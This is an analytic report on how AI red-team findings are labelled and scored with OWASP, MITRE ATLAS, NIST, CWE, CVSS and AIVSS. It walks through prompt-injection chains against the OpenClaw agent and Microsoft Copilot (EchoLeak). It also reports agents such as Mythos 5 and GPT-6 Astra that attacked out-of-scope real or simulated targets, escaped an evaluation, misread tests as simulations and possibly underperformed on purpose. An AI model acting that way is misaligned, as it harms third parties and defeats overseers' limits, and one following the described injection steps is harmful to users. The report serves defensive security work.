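Some of the grades are hard to defend. MITRE rates Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) as Feasible but discovering a system prompt (AML.T0069.002) as Demonstrated, though testers do the same thing in practice for both. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is also Feasible, even though its description refers to a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The definition of Realized may explain this, since the fraudsters targeted Arup's staff and not an AI system. Even so, filtering out the Feasible entries hides a technique that criminals already use.

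MITRE now offers such a filter, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) recommends it for prioritising emerging and mature threats. It is safer to use the filter to decide what to test first than to decide what to skip.

### Growth in the agent entries

ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when MITRE (2021) launched the website. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. The September release added 15 entries, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. Most of the entries are about agents, and they include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and taking passwords from that configuration.

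Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies from a project with MITRE's industry partners that ended with the April 2026 updates. Some of these may also be in the September figures, so adding the two sets together could count entries twice. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases.

New ATLAS entries leave gaps in the records of a team with several years of reports. A tester who poisoned an agent's memory in early 2025 had no ATLAS entry for it and had to use a broader one. A search for the new identifier will miss that report, and a chart of findings by technique will wrongly show memory poisoning starting in late 2025.

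### From a finding to a chain

Most attacks on agents take several steps, and a single identifier loses their order. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without constant supervision. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it, all from a ten-day period:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the internet. He or she read credentials from a configuration file, then used the chat window to run the agent's skills (add-on packages) and gained full control of the container it ran in.
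- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it on a public registry. They also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher built a link that took over the host computer after one click.
- The security company HiddenLayer planted an instruction in a web page and turned the agent into a remotely controlled implant.

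In HiddenLayer's attack, the page imitated OpenClaw's control tokens, the special markers that help structure the model's input. The model then silently called a tool that could run commands. The resulting script planted instructions in future system prompts, and through these the attacker could send new orders from a remote server. From this account a tester could write the following chain:

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
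|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read the planted instruction | Initial Access | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| 2 | The model called a tool that runs commands | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| 3 | The attacker's script ran | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) |
| 4 | The script changed future system prompts | Persistence | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) |
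| 5 | The agent took orders from a remote server | Command and Control | AI Agent (AML.T0108) |

Step 4 would also fit AI Agent Context Poisoning, but ATLAS counts system prompts among an agent's configuration files, so changing them looks more like Modify AI Agent Configuration. The tactic needs recording as well as the technique, because the same technique can serve different purposes. MITRE's own table lists this one under Defense Evasion because a payload can use it to switch off security features, but HiddenLayer's script used it to stay in place.

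An attack chain also shows where a defender could interrupt the attack. In the one-click attack, the link triggered a forged request to OpenClaw's local gateway, which changed the agent's configuration, disabled user confirmation and let commands run outside the sandbox. A filter for malicious prompts would not have stopped it, because it involved no prompt injection. HiddenLayer's attack also changed the configuration, so protecting those settings would have interfered with both attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls steps of this kind "chokepoint techniques". In February, MITRE had no mitigation for this one and marked it "Still Under Investigation".

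Sundar calls the techniques "likeliest" in the title of the post, but four cases are too few to support that. Researchers carried out all four, so the steps they have in common show what researchers tried in those ten days. MITRE also treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, although one incident is enough to make a technique Realized. MITRE's claim to have found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" is hard to check because the table doesn't mark them, and several of the agent entries in it had been in ATLAS since September 2025. The investigation is most useful as a set of worked examples.

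### What NIST's taxonomy adds

Two testers can record the same ATLAS technique, AML.T0051.001, for attacks that require very different access. One puts an instruction on a public web page, which anybody could do. The other puts it in a company's internal wiki, which requires an employee's account. An ATLAS entry has no field for what a particular attacker needed.

NIST's AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

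CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* lists three broad attacker goals: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. An attacker might overload a chatbot with computation until it stops responding, make it give a wrong recommendation, or get it to reveal another customer's data. NIST also has a category for misuse, which includes most jailbreaks.

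Capability is what the attacker can reach or change. In the wiki case, it is write access to internal pages. Knowledge is how much the attacker knows about the system, from black-box (the attacker can only send queries) to white-box (the attacker has the model's weights). Clients often give red teams the system prompt and the list of tools before a test starts. If the attack depended on that material, the red team should record that, or a reader will overestimate what an outsider could do. The product owner still can't dismiss the finding for that reason alone, because an outsider may be able to extract the same material from the model.

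The taxonomy dates from March 2025, before most of the ATLAS entries for agents existed, and it can't replace a chain of techniques. It is useful to a red team mainly for describing the attacker.

### The flaw behind the attack

CWE describes mistakes in products. Its closest entry to prompt injection is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions.

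MITRE's example is an application that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two CWE IDs, and the program pastes them into a prompt. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots after the second ID, and the model writes one. The developer can fix this with a line of code that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits.

The fix works because valid input has a narrow form, but an e-mail assistant can't require every e-mail to match a pattern. MITRE still rates sanitising user input as highly effective against this weakness in general, which is hard to reconcile with David C's view that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. The rating is reasonable for a form field but far too optimistic for free text.

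MITRE allows analysts to use CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities but cautions that the fault has to lie in how the product builds the prompt. The root cause may be a different weakness if the attack was a jailbreak, or if the product trusted a third-party source it should not have, as may happen in indirect injection. CWE-1427 may therefore be the wrong entry for an instruction hidden in a web page, even though it lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name.

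MITRE's CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, covers products that fail to check what a model produces. MITRE discourages using this entry for real vulnerabilities, despite its apparent match with OWASP's Improper Output Handling, because analysts often misread it and its definition may change. MITRE recommends more specific entries: CWE-94 when a product executes a model's output as code, CWE-116 when it should have encoded the output first, and CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injections. It probably suggests CWE-77 because it published CWE-1426 in July 2024, before adding CWE-1427, a more specific form of CWE-77, that November.

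MITRE warns in the same entry that prompt injection is "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". Some published vulnerabilities show how:

- In a framework for connecting applications to LLMs, an injected prompt made the service retrieve data from any address the attacker chose. MITRE records CWE-1427 followed by CWE-918, server-side request forgery, which is the failure to check where a request is going.
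- In a library that writes database queries, an injected prompt ran the attacker's Python code in place of code for drawing a chart. Here CWE-1427 leads to CWE-94, code injection.

The attacker's technique is the same in both cases, but one developer has to restrict addresses and the other has to stop running untrusted code. If a report names only the technique, the engineer has to work out which fix is needed.

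Often the weakness is not specific to AI. In April 2026 MITRE added a view to CWE, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, that collects 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI. The other 13 are familiar flaws such as missing authorisation. One of them is CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, which MITRE now also calls "Excessive Agency". MITRE admits that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses, partly because research has concentrated on the attacks.

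Counts of CWE labels are therefore a poor guide to how common prompt injection is. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. Analysts who followed the advice in CWE-1426 will have filed others under CWE-77 or CWE-94. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in the same database, lists three under CWE-1426 itself, including one in GitHub Copilot, although MITRE advises against using that label.

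### One finding with all the labels

Suppose a hotel chain's public booking assistant can open web addresses, but its system prompt limits it to bookings. Testers with an ordinary guest account tell it to ignore that limit and open an internal staff page, whose address they found in an old job advertisement. In 14 of 20 attempts, the assistant opens the page and prints the staff rota.

| Source of the label | Label | What it tells the reader |
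|---|---|---|
| ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0051.000, then AML.T0053, then AML.T0057 (LLM Data Leakage) | The guest injected a prompt, the assistant used a tool, and the model leaked data |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Goal: privacy. Capability: a guest account. Knowledge: one internal address, nothing about the model | Almost any customer could do this |
| CWE | CWE-1427, leading to CWE-918 | The prompt mixes guest text with instructions, and the tool doesn't check addresses |

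If the testers put the same instruction in a hotel review that the assistant reads, the first technique becomes AML.T0051.001 and the capability becomes posting a review. CWE-918 still applies, but the testers need to recheck whether CWE-1427 does, because the text comes from a third party. If the client had given the testers the internal address, only the knowledge entry would change. If the engineers limit the tool to the hotel's public pages, they remove the CWE-918 flaw and the rota stays private, although a guest may still be able to get the assistant to ignore its instructions.

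## Where do findings go that involve no attacker or no security breach?

The OWASP lists, ATLAS and CWE grew out of computer security, where somebody attacks a system to get something its owner wants to protect. Some red-team findings don't match that description. A chatbot may write a scam message without leaking anything. An agent may attack a stranger's server when nobody told it to, and a model may turn out to be good at breaking into networks when its testers ask it to.

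*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) separates AI security from AI safety. In the report, security includes protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. Safety means helping the systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The booking assistant that printed a staff rota failed on security. A chatbot that writes scam messages has failed on safety, though its security may be intact.

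### Harmful text from a jailbreak

Suppose a tester uses role-play to get a bank's chatbot to write a message that lures pensioners into a fake investment. The chatbot reveals no customer data and calls no tools. The tester can label the finding LLM01:2026 and AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak), but both labels describe how the tester got the message, not its content, so a message encouraging suicide would get the same labels if the tester obtained it the same way.

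A hazard taxonomy sorts outputs by the harm they could do. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, uses one in its AILuminate benchmark. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
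- sexual content, and specialised advice (medical or legal advice, for example)

The message to pensioners belongs under non-violent crimes, which include fraud. Each category has written rules for what counts as a violation, so a red team can cite a rule instead of relying on a tester's opinion. The category would be the same if the tester had simply asked for the message and the chatbot had complied, although there would then be no attack technique to record.

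Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of harmful content separately from their 40 attack techniques. Because the two taxonomies divide the field differently, a record has to name the taxonomy and version as well as the category. The paper's comparison of frameworks gives ATLAS and OWASP a "No" for content safety, which is fair in that neither sorts harmful text by subject. The rest of the comparison calls for more caution, because Cisco sells AI security and its own framework is the only one with a "Yes" in every row. ATLAS also gets a "No" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added agent entries three months earlier.

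Some outputs need both kinds of label. If the bank's chatbot reveals another customer's balance, the privacy category describes the harm, but the finding also belongs under LLM02:2026 because the chatbot has crossed an access boundary.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

People argue about where these findings belong partly because companies already have security teams to receive vulnerability reports and deadlines for fixing the flaws. A report of harmful text, however, may go to a content-policy team or to nobody.

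One argument for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is that developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, so a reliable way around those refusals defeats a safeguard. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one, and a rule against writing scams could arguably be such a policy. The same jailbreak may also do more damage in another product, since a prompt that gets a chatbot to write a scam message might get an agent to send it.

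Developers also rely on safeguards when they release models with dangerous capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Someone who gets past those safeguards gets help that OpenAI meant to withhold.

The main argument against calling a jailbreak a security breach is that the person using it hasn't gained access to anything. Other users' data is safe and the service still runs. By contrast, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that did expose users to attackers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that, under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.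 CAISI's full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI lists this work separately from red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

Critics can also point out that vulnerability catalogues are designed for flaws that a maintainer can fix by releasing a new version for people to install. But jailbreak resistance can get worse from one model to the next, as OpenAI found with the GPT-6.2 models before it adjusted their refusals. If every successful jailbreak prompt received its own identifier, the catalogue would fill with entries that nobody could close. Treating an unpatchable flaw as a class, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, would reduce the number of entries but leave the class itself open.

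The objection that harmfulness depends on policy is weaker, because access control depends on policy too. Working exploit code is a failure in a public chatbot but the intended output of a tool for vetted security researchers. Similarly, a file that anyone can read is a leak only if its owner meant to restrict it.

The argument about access justifies keeping most jailbreaks out of vulnerability catalogues, but how urgent they are depends on what the refusal was protecting. Recording the finding under a hazard category is enough if the tester got text that anyone can find with a search engine. But if the developer released the model only because it trusted the refusal to hold, its security team should handle the bypass like a serious flaw, with or without a CVE identifier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the National Cyber Security Centre explored a similar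 middle course in their September 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI describes as looking at how far cybersecurity approaches can help with generative AI.

A jailbreak record should include the hazard category, the operator's rule that the output broke, and who judged the output. It should note whether the text would be useful in practice, because instructions that sound confident may be wrong. It should also note that the tester crossed no access boundary, or a security team may waste time looking for a breach.

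### Harm from an agent that nobody attacked

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

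The same month, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents also breached internal systems, and that researchers later found the agents had built their own message board.

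Hugging Face and OpenAI need different records of this event. An intruder breached Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the usual security categories apply to its record, whether the intruder was a person or a program. OpenAI has to explain why its agents entered it, and that explanation involves no outside attacker.

AISI separates two questions that such an explanation has to answer. One is about containment: a test environment should prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. The other is about alignment, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Containment failed differently in each of the incidents from that summer, including one that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July:

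| Whose evaluation | How the agents reached outside systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI had given them internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions, no real-world harm |
| OpenAI | They broke out of the evaluation | Breach of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration left a third party's test environment online | Unauthorised access to three organisations |

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. This set-up explains how the agents were able to attack, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they did, because models differ a great deal under similar conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*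 that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. These rates apply only from that point onwards, so we can infer little from them about how often a model would reach it in a fresh run.

### Which security labels fit?

OWASP's closest entry is Rogue Agents (ASI10), which it describes as malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope, but nobody had compromised it, and the evidence doesn't settle whether its motive was malicious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations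 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. None of the security catalogues has a category for what Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, calls "severe overreach and dishonesty".

ATLAS fits less well because its techniques describe what an adversary does, mostly to an AI system, and here the AI system was the attacker. A tester could record the agent's tool calls as AML.T0053 (AI Agent Tool Invocation), but a reader would then look for the person who triggered them. Hugging Face could still use ATT&CK to describe what the intruder did inside its network.

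Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) is a reasonable second label when narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and a short list of permitted sites might have been enough for that. But if LLM03 is the only label, the finding goes to whoever runs the test network, and the model's developer may never learn that the model ignored its limits.

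### The GPT-6 Astra result

AISI then tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same behaviour before its public release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI told the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI had also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them.

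Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

Unclear instructions may account for part of the 29.2 per cent. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. AISI also tried instructions that permitted attacks only on named local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, which is harder to attribute to unclear instructions.

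A more capable model could complete more attacks than an older one even if it were no more inclined to overstep, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. However, AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that skill at completing attacks does not explain the whole difference. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

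By contrast, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in browsing and office settings. OpenAI has a stake in these results, but they may be consistent with AISI's. Coding and office work rarely require the model to attack anyone, whereas a cybersecurity evaluation does and relies on the model to stop at the boundary by itself. Neither organisation's results measure Astra's general rate of misbehaviour.

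The authorised scope is the most important field for findings of this kind. In AISI's July test, according to OpenAI, the agents were to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", and the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. A tester can compare an agent's actions with that scope without guessing why the agent took them. AISI takes a similar approach to cheating in its evaluations, where each task has a defined scope and rules.

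The record should then include what the agent did beyond that scope, how many runs it did this in, and whether the targets were real. It should also list the disabled safeguards and quote any reply the agent got when it asked for permission. If the model reasoned that it was in a simulation, the record should include that too, but it is not a reason to dismiss the finding. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons this way.

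### Evidence of a dangerous capability

When testers ask a model to break into a test network and it does, it has followed its instructions. If the testers had turned off its safeguards, no safeguard failed either. The result still matters because it indicates what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed or were missing.

Several AI developers have frontier safety frameworks for such findings, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and set out what the developer will do when a model reaches one. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement.

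A finding under such a framework leads to restrictions on the model. In August 2026, while preparing for possible Critical capabilities in Astra, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses for risky actions. If the same result were filed under an OWASP category, an engineer would look for a bug to fix.

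Results from AISI's hardest cyber range show how much detail a capability record needs. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company and has no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

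Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake in the range also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. "Every completed run" excludes any runs that did not finish, so a record should also give how many runs were started.

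A model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence than a success. OpenAI saw more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. thezvi worries that models may deliberately underperform, particularly on biology tests, where some scores fell slightly. Testers who record a failure should therefore describe how hard they tried to get the model to succeed, and should not claim that it lacks the capability.

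The frameworks are weaker than ATLAS and CWE in one respect, because the developer writes the thresholds and decides whether its own model has reached them. A company that only builds on the model usually has no such framework, so its red team has to send a capability finding to the model's developer and rely on the developer's judgement. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor that covers hazards as well as incidents, and it notes that Astra's release had caused no reported harm. But the monitor's summary is AI-generated and has no place for test conditions, so it cannot replace a technical record.

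The record should name the capability, the framework and its version, and the threshold. "Critical" alone is ambiguous because CVSS also uses it for the most severe vulnerabilities.

One test can also produce both a capability finding and a vulnerability. OpenAI built a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, to measure how well Astra could write exploits. During the test, the model discovered and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. Astra's score belongs in the capability record, but the zero-days need separate records because the maintainers can fix them whatever OpenAI decides about the model.

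## How severe is a finding when the attack works only some of the time?

The testers who attacked the hotel's booking assistant got the staff rota in 14 of 20 attempts. Whoever schedules the repair needs to know how much harm the leak could do and how reliably an attacker could repeat it. Many companies rate the harm with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate.

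### The CVSS base score

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams, released version 4.0 of its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) in November 2023. In the specification, the base metrics describe the flaw itself, and the vendor or a tester usually sets them. Customers can then adjust the score with a threat metric, which covers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover how well their own systems are protected and how much those systems matter. If they don't, the calculation assumes the worst case for both.

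| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does the attacker have to get round a built-in defence? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Does the attack depend on particular conditions when the system runs? | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None, Low, High |
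| User Interaction (UI) | Does anyone other than the attacker have to take part? | None, Passive, Active |
| VC, VI, VA | How far does the vulnerable system lose confidentiality, integrity and availability? | None, Low, High |
| SC, SI, SA | How far do other ("subsequent") systems lose them? | None, Low, High |

Analysts write their choices as a vector string. For the staff rota it could be CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:L/SI:N/SA:N. The testers had a guest account, but FIRST generally does not count accounts that attackers can create for themselves, so Privileges Required is None. This vector scores 6.9, at the top of the Medium band. High starts at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too. For a flaw in an AI system, the vector is more useful than the score because it shows which judgements the analyst made.

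### Metrics that are hard to set for a model

FIRST tells analysts scoring Attack Complexity to assume that the attacker already knows the flaw perfectly, and not to count the time or the number of attempts an attack takes. Such an attacker already has the wording that gets past the model's refusal training and the filters around it, and only needs to send it. Low therefore seems right for a prompt that works on every copy of the product, even though getting past these defences might suggest High. High seems right for a prompt that the attacker has to rework for each target. Many prompts fall somewhere between these, and two careful testers could score them differently.

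Attack Requirements is the CVSS metric closest to a success rate. One of FIRST's examples is a race condition, which an attacker can exploit only if two operations happen to coincide, so the attack may need several attempts. An attack on a model that samples its words at random may also need repeating. FIRST reserves None for attacks that the attacker can expect to carry out in "all or most instances", which suggests None for 14 successes in 20 attempts and Present for 2 in 100. One objection is that random sampling is part of how the model works, not a condition of a particular deployment. For the staff rota, choosing Present lowers the score to 6.3, which is still Medium.

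User Interaction is difficult to score for indirect prompt injection because the victim often triggers the attack by doing something ordinary. The Passive value in CVSS 4.0 covers involuntary steps such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. Asking an assistant to summarise the inbox is similar. Active would apply if the user had to approve a warning, and None would apply if the agent read the inbox on a schedule.

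The analyst also has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST treats a component as part of the system if it serves only that system. A document store that only the booking assistant uses would be part of the assistant, but the staff site is a separate system because employees use it too. OWASP advises analysts to score an agent on all the systems it can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. FIRST asks them to score a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve. Following OWASP's advice could mean counting every internal page the assistant can open, but the testers opened only one. Their evidence supports a rating of Low, and they can list the other pages in a note.

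CVSS is little use for scoring jailbreaks that only produce text. When a bank's chatbot writes a scam message, no system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, so all the impact metrics are None and the score is 0.0, however much money the message could cost the people who receive it.

### EchoLeak and its several scores

The attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak secrets through markdown is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, the hidden instructions arrived in an e-mail. They took effect when the victim later asked Copilot for help with a routine task and Copilot retrieved the e-mail as context. The leaked data could come from OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams.

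According to the security company Field Effect, Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, which is Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5, which is High. Both used CVSS 3.1, the previous version. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vector and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces NVD's. They agree that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. They differ on two metrics:

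| Metric in version 3.1 | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity: does the attacker alter anything? | Low | None |
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Scope accounts for most of the gap. Changing only Scope in NVD's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and also setting integrity impact to low adds the remaining 0.7.

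The vectors don't include the analysts' reasons, but both positions are defensible. Copilot is built to read a company's files, so an analyst can treat Copilot and the files as one system and leave Scope unchanged. Microsoft's decision to mark Scope as changed makes sense if permissions define the boundary. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says that Copilot follows strict permission models and that EchoLeak bypassed them. It quotes the researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer, while NVD may have looked for altered files and found none.

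Version 4.0 has no Scope metric, so an analyst can record the loss from the files separately from any loss in Copilot itself. The analyst could also set User Interaction to Passive, which describes a victim who asks a routine question better than None does. NVD already displays version 4.0 scores, according to its *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, but the EchoLeak entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the version 4.0 score as pending.

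Microsoft's vector also records that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These details lower the score to 8.1, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows for a later Copilot flaw with an identical vector. A 9.3 in a headline, an 8.1 in one database and a 7.5 in another may therefore all be correctly calculated scores for the same flaw.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which analysts reach a decision by answering a few questions, without using numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives CISA's answers: no known exploitation, an attack that criminals could automate, and total technical impact. The record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first called the impact partial. Even without numbers, it was hard to decide how much of the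 system an attacker gains by controlling Copilot's answers.

None of these assessments records how often the e-mail worked.

### AIVSS, a score for agents

OWASP's AIVSS adds to a CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March. OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent with tools, memory and autonomy than in a passive program. The formula is:

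AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

CVSS is the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten agent factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is theoretical. M is 1.00 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong and validated. The amount added to the CVSS score is a fraction of the gap between that score and 10.

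In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection over many conversations to shift the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1 and the assistant these factors:

| Factor | What raises it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Broad or powerful tools | 0.0 |
| Language | Plain language that directly drives actions | 1.0 |
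| Context | Decisions based on broad data about the surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Different behaviour for identical input | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Actions that nobody can trace to a reason | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts between sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions while running | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own prompts, tools or code | 1.0 |

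F is 6.5. The distance from 2.1 to 10 is 7.9, and 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to 2.1 gives 7.08. With no mitigation M is 1, so the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw's rating from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises constraining the agent, for example by shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the flaw.

The starting score of 2.1 is questionable. OWASP set Attack Complexity to High because the attack takes skill and trial and error, but FIRST excludes the number of attempts from that metric. OWASP also set User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but that metric is about people other than the attacker. Correcting either setting would raise the CVSS score, so the agent's features would account for less of the final result than they do in the example.

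The formula also clusters scores near the top of the scale. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. OWASP may have picked serious cases, and it assumes no mitigation in any of them, but a team with a long list of findings needs a score that separates them. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.0 would get 6.3 in the online assistant, because the uplift depends on the agent. Partial mitigation limits any score to 8.3, which is below Critical, and strong mitigation limits it to 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor behind the 6.7 limit provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

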